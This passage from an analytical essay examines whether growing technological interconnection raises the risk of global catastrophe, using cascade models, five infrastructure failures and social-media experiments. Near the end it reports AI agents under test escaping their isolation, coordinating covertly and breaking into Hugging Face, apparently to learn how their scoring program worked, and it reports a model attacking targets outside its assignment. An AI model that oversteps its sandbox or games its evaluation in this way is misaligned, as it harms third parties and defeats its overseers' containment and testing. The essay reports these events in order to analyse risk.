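Growth in the number of pairs has also slowed, from about 32% a year in the late 2000s to under 7%, though the overall 40-fold rise can make the growth of connection sound explosive.

Odlyzko and Tilly also argued from how companies behave. Suppose a network with ten million members could merge with one that has a million. If value follows Metcalfe's rule, both gain equally and neither should refuse, yet large networks have often resisted connecting to small ones. If value follows *n* log *n*, the smaller network gains about two and a half times as much, which would explain why the larger one hesitates or asks for payment. Van Hove (2014) accepted the mathematics but replied that total gains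 differ from gains per member. Each member of the small network gains ten million possible contacts, while each member of the large one gains only a million, so the large network could lose its lead over its rival even if Metcalfe was right. Van Hove later added that Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly had offered no data from real networks.

Which rule is right matters little for existential risk, because both estimate how useful a network is to its members. Most of the pairs they count never communicate. If each of the 6.3 billion users had a thousand contacts, only about one possible pair in six million would be in use, and even some of those links may not be needed by anyone.

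### Measuring dependence

Dependence can grow without any new connection. Suppose a hospital stores its patient records on a cloud company's computers and also keeps a paper copy. If it stops printing the copy, the numbers of users, devices and links stay the same, and traffic barely changes. But the hospital can no longer treat patients safely when those computers stop working.

A direct measure would be the share of essential services that stop when a given network or supplier stops. To calculate it, a government would list services such as water, power, hospitals, payments and food distribution, and weight each by the number of people it serves. It would then find out which services would fail without each large supplier, and how soon. The time matters because a water company with a manual backup might manage for a day but not for a month.

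Asking each service to name its suppliers can miss dependencies that those suppliers share. Suppose ten hospitals buy their records software from five companies, two hospitals to each. If four of the companies rent their computers from the same cloud supplier, that supplier's failure could stop eight hospitals, even though a list of the hospitals' direct suppliers would show only two depending on any one company. Drills in which staff switch a supplier off would find more of these hidden links than a questionnaire, but running one in a working hospital would require careful preparation.

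Concentration is easier to measure. Economists often square each supplier's market share and add up the squares, which gives the chance that two customers picked at random use the same supplier. With four cloud companies of equal size, the result is 0.25. If one company has 70% of the market and three others have 10% each, it is 0.52. Revenue shares would be misleading here, since a film-streaming service might pay far more than a hospital. It would be better to use each company's share of essential services.

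Concentration can make failures rarer but more widespread. Suppose one large supplier that fails on one day in a thousand replaces ten small ones that each fail, independently, on one day in a hundred. The average customer then loses service on a tenth as many days, but all the customers lose it at once, which would almost never have happened before. Someone worried about ordinary inconvenience should welcome the change, but someone worried about a worldwide disaster might not.

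The ITU's yearly assessment covers internet use, subscriptions, traffic, prices, skills, network coverage and phone ownership, but neither of these measures. Its data on internet banking come closer, because people who bank online at least rely on the network for something important. Whether they could still buy food if the network failed depends on how many shops take cash. The evidence for the first premise is therefore strongest for quantities such as traffic and weakest for dependence, which matters most to the rest of the argument.

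### AI agents and brain implants

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions on other systems, such as changing a company's code, buying goods or giving instructions to another agent. The world's population does not limit the number of agents. If there were a million agents today and their number grew 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI workers, they would outnumber human internet users in less than three years. The number of possible pairs of agents would grow about 625-fold a year.

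But that estimate describes what developers' computers could support. How many agents people use, and what they let those agents access, depend on cost, trust and demand. Ericsson's forecast of 20 billion mobile-connected machines shows the danger of confusing what is possible with what customers will buy.

Even a careful count of agents could mislead. One program might start a thousand agents for ten minutes and then shut them down, and thousands can run in a single data centre without adding a device to Cisco's series. An agent that summarises documents for its owner adds little risk of a wider failure, however many copies run. A more useful count would cover agents that can move money, change software or control equipment without a person's approval, and messages between agents with different owners. The concentration measure applies here too, because if most companies' agents run on the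 same AI model, a fault in that model could affect all those companies at once, even if their agents never exchange a message.

Brain-computer implants, which let a person control a machine through brain signals, add far less to the total. Even a million of them would be only one for every 6,300 internet users, and many of the recipients would already be online. But a recipient could be extremely dependent on the implant. A paralysed person who speaks through one may lose the ability to speak if its maker stops maintaining the software.

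## How connections spread a failure, and what stops it

A link between two parts of a system can carry either failure or help from one to the other. Whether growing connection makes a worldwide failure more likely depends on which effect is stronger. Simple mathematical models show what this balance depends on, but they can't measure it for the real world.

### A simple cascade

Suppose a part fails, and it has *k* links to parts that still work. The failure passes along each link with probability *p*, so the part causes *kp* further failures on average. If each newly failed part also has *k* links to working parts, the next round brings (*kp*)² failures, and so on. As long as *kp* is below one, the mean size of the cascade, counting the first failure, is

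1 + *kp* + (*kp*)² + … = 1/(1 − *kp*)

If *p* is 0.2, four links give a *kp* of 0.8 and a mean cascade of five parts. The mean rises to ten parts with an average of 4.5 links, and to fifty with 4.9. At five links, each failure causes one more on average. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, find the same balance at the start of a cascade in networks on the point of collapse. With six links, *kp* is 1.2 and a single failure can spread through the whole system, though about 63% of first failures still die out by chance.

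Adding links often lowers *p*, assumed constant so far, because the neighbours of a failed part share its load. Suppose every failed part sheds 12 units of load equally onto its neighbours, and each neighbour's spare capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10 units. With two links, each neighbour receives 6 units and has an even chance of failing, so *kp* is one. With three links, each receives 4 units, *p* drops to 0.25, and the mean cascade is four parts. With four links, the mean cascade is two parts, and with six, no neighbour fails. But if the load doubles to 24 units, six links give a *kp* of 1.5, and a system-wide failure is possible again.

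More links therefore reduce the danger if *p* falls faster than *k* rises, and increase it otherwise.

### Parts that can withstand one failure

Some failures spread only when several neighbours have already failed. A depositor might ignore one friend who withdraws her savings but join a run on the bank if half of his friends do. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, assigns each part a threshold, the fraction of its neighbours that must change state before it changes too. With a threshold of one fifth, a part with five links or fewer gives way after a single neighbour does, while a part with ten links needs two. Watts calls parts that a single neighbour can tip "vulnerable". A small shock can spread widely only if the vulnerable parts link up into a cluster that runs through the whole network, which happens when

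Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *s*ₖ *v*ₖ > *z*

Here *s*ₖ is the share of parts with *k* links, *v*ₖ is the chance that such a part is vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of links. Dividing both sides by *z* gives a version of the *kp* rule, in which following a link must lead, on average, to more than one further link through a vulnerable part.

Adding links raises this sum by letting each part reach more others, but lowers it by leaving fewer parts vulnerable. If every threshold is one fifth, a part is vulnerable when it has five links or fewer. With random links, 79% of parts are vulnerable when the average is four links, but only 19% are when the average is eight. By Watts's formula, large cascades are possible at this threshold only when the average is between about one and 5.8 links. Below that range the network is in fragments, and above it most parts are too stable. If the threshold is one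 tenth, the range extends to nearly 14 links.

The upper end of the range is more worrying than the lower end. Near the lower end, cascades come in many sizes, so people see medium ones before they see a huge one. At the upper end, most shocks die out almost at once, but a rare few that look no different at the start affect a large part of the network. A long record of small failures in a densely connected system is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

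When Watts simulated networks of 10,000 parts, large cascades occurred over roughly the range of connectivity he had calculated. But *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports large cascades in simulated networks with far more links than the theory's upper limit, so that limit is not a reliable safety margin for engineers.

The fractional threshold suits people who weigh what others are doing, but not a computer virus, which needs only one contact. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two kinds of spread. With an average of five links, a disease spreads widely if it passes along each link with a probability above roughly 20%, while a threshold cascade requires thresholds below roughly 20%. At ten links both figures fall to 10%, so the disease spreads more easily and the threshold cascade less easily. Adding links could therefore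 make a population more vulnerable to malicious software but less vulnerable to panic.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need power. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), the 2003 blackout in Italy prompted the best-known model of this problem. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, pair each node in one network with a node in another. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network. The cascade then goes back and forth:

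1. Some nodes in network A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The losses cut other nodes in A off from its main cluster, so those nodes and their partners fail too.
3. The new losses cut off more nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail.
4. This continues until no more nodes are cut off or nothing is left.

Suppose each network has an average of four random links per node, and half the nodes in A fail. If A didn't depend on B, 40% of its original nodes would still work. When A does depend on B, the calculated share still working falls from 40% after the first stage to 25%, then 13%, then zero.

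A single network of this kind declines smoothly as nodes fail, and it loses its main cluster only when three quarters of them are gone. The interdependent pair collapses after losing 39%, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to zero. A few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, make a single network sturdier against random failures, but they make the pair more fragile because a hub's partner in the other network may have only one link.

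Links within each network still help. With an average of eight links per node instead of four, the pair can lose 69% of its nodes before it collapses. The danger comes from each network's dependence on the other, which supports the earlier point that dependence matters more than the number of users or devices.

The model leaves out most of what engineers do to prevent such a collapse. No node has a battery or a second supplier, and nobody repairs anything. Each node depends on exactly one partner, chosen at random, while real operators may know which connections matter most and protect those. Even in the model, a small failure destroys everything only when the networks have barely enough links to work. A loss of 2% is enough only if nodes average about 2.5 links each, close to the minimum of roughly 2.45 at which the networks can work at all.

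### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Loans between banks can share out a loss or pass it on. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, model *n* banks of equal size that have lent to one another. Each bank earns *a* and owes *v* to outsiders such as depositors, whom it must pay first, so it has *a* − *v* to spare. One bank then suffers a loss. The effect depends on whether the loss is above or below

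*n*(*a* − *v*)

which is the spare money in the whole system. Take ten banks with large debts to one another and one unit each to spare, so the critical loss is ten units. The table shows how many fail.

| Who lends to whom | Loss of 8 units | Loss of 12 units |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

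When every bank lends to every other, a loss of eight units leaves the bank that suffers it seven units short. Its nine creditors lose 0.78 units each, which they can afford. A loss of 12 costs them 1.22 units each, and they all fail. If the banks are split into separate groups, the smaller loss does more damage than under full linking because each group has less spare money to absorb it. The larger loss does less damage because fewer banks are exposed. With separate groups, much of the loss falls on the affected group's depositors instead of on the other five banks.

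If losses of 8 were nine times as common as losses of 12, an average of 1.9 banks would fail per loss with full linking, compared with five with separate groups. Someone who wanted to keep the average number of failures low would choose full linking. But some banks survive the larger loss only with separate groups, so someone worried about total collapse might accept the higher average. Bankers and engineers who are responsible for ordinary performance have little reason to accept it, which is one way the danger could be neglected even if everyone understood it.

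Acemoglu and colleagues' result depends on something like bankruptcy, where harm jumps once a loss passes a certain size. It would be a poor guide to systems in which effects pass along links in simple proportion. In such systems, they say, the ring is as stable as any other arrangement of equally connected parts. They also show that scaling up every debt makes the banks more fragile, even though the number of links stays the same.

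*Cascades of Failure and Extinction in Evolving Complex Systems* (Ormerod and Colbaugh, 2006) models a network whose links can grow over time. The model has 100 agents on a circle, each with a fitness between zero and one. At every step, a shock of random size hits a random stretch of the circle and kills any agent there whose fitness is lower than the shock. Agents can form alliances, which raise their fitness but also pass on part of any shock that hits an ally.

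With uniformly distributed shocks and no alliances, 24.8% of extinction events killed at most a tenth of the agents, and 0.98% killed more than nine tenths. When agents had about 50 alliances each, these shares rose to 72.5% and 2.74%. So the typical event became much smaller, but the share that killed more than nine tenths almost tripled. With two other shock distributions, that share rose about 24-fold and 18-fold but stayed below 1%.

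These figures are shares of extinction events, so if alliances also made those events rarer, the chance of a near-total extinction at each step rose by less than the shares did. The results also depend on the assumption that each additional alliance adds less fitness than the last. A new agent with the same fitness replaces each dead one at the next step, so even a near-total extinction is temporary.

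### Does extinction risk rise steeply with connectivity?

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) claim that extinction risk increases "dramatically and nonlinearly" as connectivity increases. They cite only a 2006 study of predators and prey for that sentence, but they also give a broader argument. They argue that local, independent harms largely average out, with no single one dominating the total, but that when harms can spread, one event may outweigh all the others together. Oceans, mountains and differences in climate have kept most natural disasters local, but transport and communication now bypass those barriers.

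The *kp* rule supports part of the claim. With *p* fixed at 0.2, going from 4 links to 4.9 multiplies the mean cascade by ten. But Taleb and his colleagues have to assume that extra links mostly carry harm, and the other models show that this isn't always true. In Watts's model, enough extra links stop large cascades. In the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, links within a network protect it. Loans between banks make them safer until a loss exceeds what they can absorb together. Ormerod and Colbaugh come closest to supporting the claim, but the share of near-total failures rose anywhere from threefold to 24-fold depending on the shocks, and the population in their model recovers at once from "extinction".

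The claim is therefore plausible for links that create dependence without a backup, and for shocks too large for the connected parts to absorb, but it isn't a general law about connectivity. Even where it holds, it concerns the failure of a system's parts, and none of these models shows that people couldn't survive and rebuild without them.

Taleb and colleagues might answthat waiting for such proof is a mistake, because no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. They treat the harm of extinction as infinite, so any real chance of it outweighs every benefit. That may justify forbidding a reckless experiment, but it is little help in setting priorities. A danger with a one-in-ten chance and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance would both have infinite expected harm, so a funder would have no way to choose between them.

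In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) used historical data to test whether risks set each other off. They took the 50 risks in the World Economic Forum's 2013 report and searched news and other records to find the months from 2000 to 2012 in which each was under way. A model in which risks could start on their own or be set off by others matched the record significantly better than one in which they could only start on their own.

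They also estimated how many other risks each one sets off on average, which corresponds to *kp*. Severe income disparity had the highest estimate. Cyber attacks happened often but set off few other risks, which is evidence against them being the most likely start of a worldwide cascade. This evidence is weak because experts chose which risks to link, and they may have chosen links they remembered from the same 13 years. The data also end before AI agents came into use.

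### Failures with a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, many parts fail together because they share a weakness, such as the same faulty software, and something triggers it in all of them. The parts don't make one another fail, so cutting the links between them wouldn't help, though it would stop a cascade. A cascade usually spreads outwards from where it began, while a common cause can stop distant parts at the same moment.

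Backups protect less when they share a weakness. Suppose a power station has three controllers, any one of which can run it, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one day in a billion. If instead 5% of each controller's failures come from a software fault that stops all three at once, the station loses control on about one day in 20,000. Adding a fourth controller with the same software would hardly reduce that risk.

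Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply this to foundation models, which are large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. Products built on the same model can share its defects. The paper cites evidence that a model which writes insecure code may also give malicious advice, and that some attacks work on several models with similar designs. Companies that buy from different AI suppliers may therefore share a weakness without knowing it.

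A common-cause failure can also start a cascade. If a bad update stops 1,000 widely scattered parts and *kp* is 0.8, about 5,000 fail in all. Simultaneous failures can also defeat the protection that links provide. A part with ten links and a threshold of one fifth withstands the loss of one neighbour but not two, and banks that can absorb one failure may not absorb several at once. In the model of interdependent networks, the pair collapsed only after losing 39% of its nodes. A fault in software that most of them run is one of the few ways to lose that many at once.

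### Remedies and their costs

The models give reasons to expect several remedies to work, but they don't estimate how much the remedies would lower the chance of a worldwide failure.

If a system is split into **separable modules**, groups with few links between them, a cascade may destroy one module and spare the rest. The drawback, as in the banking table, is that each module has to survive medium shocks without help from the others. Separation also doesn't protect against a fault in software that every module uses.

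**Circuit breakers.** A circuit breaker leaves a link in place and cuts it only when a failure starts to spread, so the parts can still share small shocks. In the case with six links and a *kp* of 1.2, breakers that block a third of transmissions reduce *kp* to 0.8 and the mean cascade to five parts. Breakers have to act early because failures can multiply quickly. If each failure causes three more every minute, a single failure leads to 59,000 new ones in the tenth minute. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that regulators may have to step in before they fully understand a problem, because stepping in later may not work. But acting early also leads to false alarms, which cut off healthy parts. In a network that shares load, this pushes their load onto the other parts and may start the cascade the breaker was meant to prevent.

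**Diverse suppliers.** Taleb and his colleagues recommend spreading exposure equally over many sources of risk, so that no single error is ruinous. They add that this works best when the sources are uncorrelated, which AI models with similar designs may not be. The suppliers also have to be interchangeable. A service that can run on any one of ten suppliers survives the loss of nine, but a service that needs all ten is down almost 10% of the time if each supplier is independently down 1% of the time. For customers, diversity means higher prices, more staff training and more products to keep secure.

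**Staged updates.** A company can install new software on a few machines, wait, and then install it on the rest. Taleb and colleagues point out that evolution works similarly, because a new variant becomes common only gradually, as it survives. Suppose a company has a million machines, tries each update on 10,000 of them first, and catches every bad update there. If one update in 1,000 would stop every machine it reaches, staging prevents an average of 990 stoppages per update. But if the update closes a security hole, the other 990,000 machines stay exposed during the wait. If attackers break into 0.1% of them, and a break-in is as bad as a stoppage, the break-ins cancel the benefit. The trial can also miss a fault that appears only on a certain date.

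**Manual fallback.** Staff who can run a service by hand protect it against both cascades and shared software faults, because the service no longer depends on the systems that fail. In the model of interdependent networks, if every node in A had a fallback for what B provides, A would keep 40% of its nodes after losing half, instead of none. But people forget skills they never use, so the operator has to pay for regular drills, and the fallback may rely on the same phones or electricity as the system it replaces without anyone noticing. Manual work is also slower. If a hospital treats 100 patients a day with its computers and 40 without them, a ten-day outage leaves 600 people waiting. Working at 20% above its normal pace, the hospital would need another 30 days to treat them.

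## What connected technology has disrupted so far

Real failures show which mechanisms operate outside the models and how much damage they do. The five cases below are among the best documented since 2010. They aren't a random sample, because investigators study large or strange failures and rarely look at the ones that stopped early.

### The flash crash, May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, a program sold the contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster.

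The selling reached the stock market through traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Share indices that were already down more than 4% that day fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) by the SEC, the American market regulator. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 pm levels.

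The fall in futures ended when the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and 36 minutes after the sale began, futures were almost back to their earlier price. The exchanges then cancelled trades in 286 securities, by the SEC's count. They cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the securities' earlier prices, so an investor who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back.

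This could happen without any part of the market malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds, behaved much as they had on the three previous days. But the traders who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, less than a tenth of the planned sale. As in the banking model, the links could absorb small shocks but passed on a large one.

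### NotPetya, June 2017

Hackers from Russian military intelligence planted a back door in tax software that many firms in Ukraine used, and released NotPetya, a destructive program, through it. The program looked like ransomware, but the attackers could not restore the data of anyone who paid. NotPetya spread by itself across company networks, and from Ukrainian subsidiaries to parent companies abroad.

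Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identify eight large listed companies that the NotPetya cyberattack hit directly. The companies reported about $1.8 billion in losses, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. Their customers, who could not get what they had ordered, lost an estimated $7.3 billion more. An earlier version of the study put the customers' losses at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*), so the estimate depends heavily on method. It also leaves out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and hospitals.

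Maersk took ten days to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Its volume fell by only 20% during that time because staff handled the rest by hand. FedEx's European delivery business lost its systems, and customers still faced delays six weeks later. The disruption at each company ended as technicians rebuilt its machines. Until then, affected customers relied on cash reserves and bank credit.

This cascade seems to have ended quickly. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, or on the suppliers of the companies hit. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its computer systems.

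### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update with a rule that needed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Computers crashed when they tried to read the missing input. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's tests had accepted any value for the 21st input, so they never exposed the mismatch.

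The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, in which one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million devices without any machine passing the fault to another. So many crashed because CrowdStrike did not try the update on a small group of machines before sending it to everyone else. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number affected at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

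CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the update, but technicians still had to repair the ones that had crashed. Ten days later, the number of online Windows computers running the software was back to about 99% of its earlier level, which is within normal weekly variation.

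Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. Healthcare bore $1.94 billion of the loss, more than any other sector, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published its figure five days after the crash, so the figure is at best a rough guide. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the kind of update that caused the crash in stages and letting customers choose when to install it.

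### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and the whole Iberian Peninsula lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, finds a combination of causes. Some conventional power stations did less to control voltage than the rules required, and many solar and wind plants did not respond to voltage at all. Grid operators had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to connect it manually and ran out of time.

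ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events to the second. At 12:32:57, plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Within the next 20 seconds, plants elsewhere in south-western Spain producing another 1,655 megawatts also disconnected, bringing the loss to about 6% of demand in the two countries. Each disconnection removed plants that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic defences then cut off customers, which helps when power is short but could not stop the voltage from rising. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

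UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that nearly 60 million people live in the area that lost power. A small part of south-western France had a brief disturbance, and the rest of Europe had none. Operators restored supply in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. They restarted power stations that need no outside supply and drew power from France and Morocco over links that had been unable to prevent the blackout.

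News reports and officials attributed a handful of deaths to the blackout, and *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* counts eight. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025) estimates 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days. The 95% interval runs from −35 to 330, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate.

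### The Amazon cloud outage, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. It runs several independent copies of the program that updates the internet addresses of its database service, DynamoDB, so that losing one copy does no harm. On 19 October 2025, one copy in the Northern Virginia region fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one, just as another copy was deleting old lists. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this conflict between copies meant to prevent failures left DynamoDB with no address, so nothing could connect to it.

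Other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new virtual computers. During the outage, that service lost track of its physical servers. When DynamoDB returned, the service had so many servers to register again that each attempt timed out before it finished. The backlog delayed network settings for new machines, and an automatic health check then classed working machines as faulty and removed them from service. False alarms like this make circuit breakers risky. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal.

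Engineers restored the missing addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, until they had limited incoming requests, restarted overloaded servers and worked through the queues. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies.

An Amazon Web Services outage drew 11 million complaints to a website that tracks outages, according to CBS News' *Here's what experts say the Amazon Web Services outage reveals*. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that the outage affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) puts American companies' losses at $500–650 million. CyberCube's early estimate of insured losses worldwide was $38 million to $581 million (Carrier Management, 2025).

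### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Extent | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Share indices down a further 5–6%; extreme prices in over 300 securities | 36 minutes | Mostly reversed; trades cancelled in 286 securities |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Eight large listed companies and their customers | 10 days to rebuild Maersk's systems; delays at FedEx after six weeks | $1.8 billion direct, $7.3 billion among customers |
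| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million devices | Update live for 78 minutes; recovery about 10 days | $5.4 billion, large American companies only |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Nearly 60 million people | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Eight reported deaths; 147 excess deaths in Spain (−35 to 330) |
| AWS, 2025 | Over 2,000 large organisations, possibly 70,000 in all | 14.5 hours | $500–650 million, American companies only |

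Even the largest of these losses, NotPetya's $9.1 billion, was only about 0.01 per cent of world output in 2017.

Recovery usually took much longer than the failure itself. The Spanish grid collapsed in under half a minute and took 16 hours to restore. CrowdStrike's update was live for little more than an hour, but recovery took much longer. Faster repair might therefore reduce losses more than faster detection would, at least for failures like these.

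Recovery also relied on something the failure had not disabled. Maersk had staff who could work on paper, its customers had banks that would lend, and Spain had neighbours with electricity. A failure that disabled those as well could last far longer, but these cases don't show how much longer.

### COVID-19 and air travel

The Covid pandemic is the deadliest event that modern networks have spread. Infected passengers carried the virus between continents within weeks. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, including deaths from both the virus and the disruption around it.

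It's doubtful how much of this toll air travel caused, and its main effect was to leave people less time to prepare. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimates that closing Wuhan in January 2020 delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already left. The closure reduced the number of cases exported to other countries by nearly 80% at first, but even a 90% cut in travel to and from China would have made little difference to the epidemic unless people also reduced transmission locally. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people when there were hardly any passenger flights.

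Covid is good evidence that connection can spread a danger, but it was not a technology failure like the five cases above. The aeroplanes that carried infected passengers worked as designed. Covid therefore doesn't show that failures of software or power could kill on that scale. Connection also helped people respond. Chinese scientists put the virus's genome online in January 2020, and regulators in several countries had authorised vaccines by the end of the year.

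### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyber attacks. The test was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another and from real targets, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation published in August by METR, an AI testing organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

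METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's own report, the company did not find until 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

Later tests suggest the problem did not end with those agents. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web, describes a September report by the UK's AI Security Institute on an early version of the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The released version has safeguards that the tested one lacked.

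The July incident cost far less than NotPetya, as far as anyone has reported, and no essential service stopped. The incident matters to the claim about connected technology because the agents created their own links. A survey of authorised connections would have found 1,200 isolated agents, and an engineer relying on that isolation to contain a fault would have been wrong. One incident in a test built around hacking can't show how often agents doing ordinary work would behave this way.

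### Social media and political division

Connected technology might also do political damage without any service going down, by spreading falsehoods or making opponents hate one another. A divided country could then respond badly to a pandemic or a military crisis. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in large randomised experiments.

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on several studies of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months, replacing some users' usual feed with one that put the newest posts first. People with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content,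 but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 23,377 users. Reducing how much users saw from people and pages that shared their politics by about a third had no measurable effect on polarisation or belief in false claims.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users. From those willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, they chose a group at random and paid them to do it. Deactivating reduced polarisation on political issues by about 0.16 standard deviations and knowledge of the news by about 0.19. It also made people slightly happier, but did not significantly change how much they disliked the other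 party.

A much larger study in 2020 did not find the same fall in polarisation. Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and had some of them deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). The effects on polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were all close to zero. Deactivation slightly reduced political participation, mainly online.

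Leaving Facebook can also worsen people's views of other ethnic groups. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues asked users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Among 353 participants, those who left Facebook had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups afterward than those who stayed, perhaps because they spent the week mostly among their own group.

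### Why these experiments can't settle the question

A person who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it. Her friends repeat what they read there, newspapers cover what spreads there, and politicians write speeches to do well there. Both groups in the experiment are exposed to these effects, so comparing them can't measure the effects or show how society would have developed if nobody had used Facebook.

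Weeks are also short compared with the years it takes a country to become polarised. If social media raised polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the rise would be an enormous 1.2 standard deviations after ten years, but only about 0.014 after six weeks. In a simple comparison of two groups of 10,000 people, chance alone often produces a difference that large. Leaving social media for six weeks might also not undo years of earlier influence.

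The 2020 studies also took place in an autumn when Meta had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation on Facebook. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that the ordinary feed, which the studies used for comparison, may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual. This may have made the difference between the groups smaller than it would have been at another time.

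Comparing whole communities avoids some of these problems. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use, and that this link disappeared during local internet outages. This approach includes the effect neighbours have on one another, which experiments on individuals miss. But the study covers one kind of violence in one country, and towns with many Facebook users may differ in other ways. The experiments are good evidence against large, quick effects on individual users, but whether social media has made whole societies less able to handle a crisis is still an open question.

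### Whether the largest losses are growing

In its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund estimated that extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. Most reported losses were around $500,000. World output in dollars grew by about a third over the same period, so economic growth explains little of the rise.

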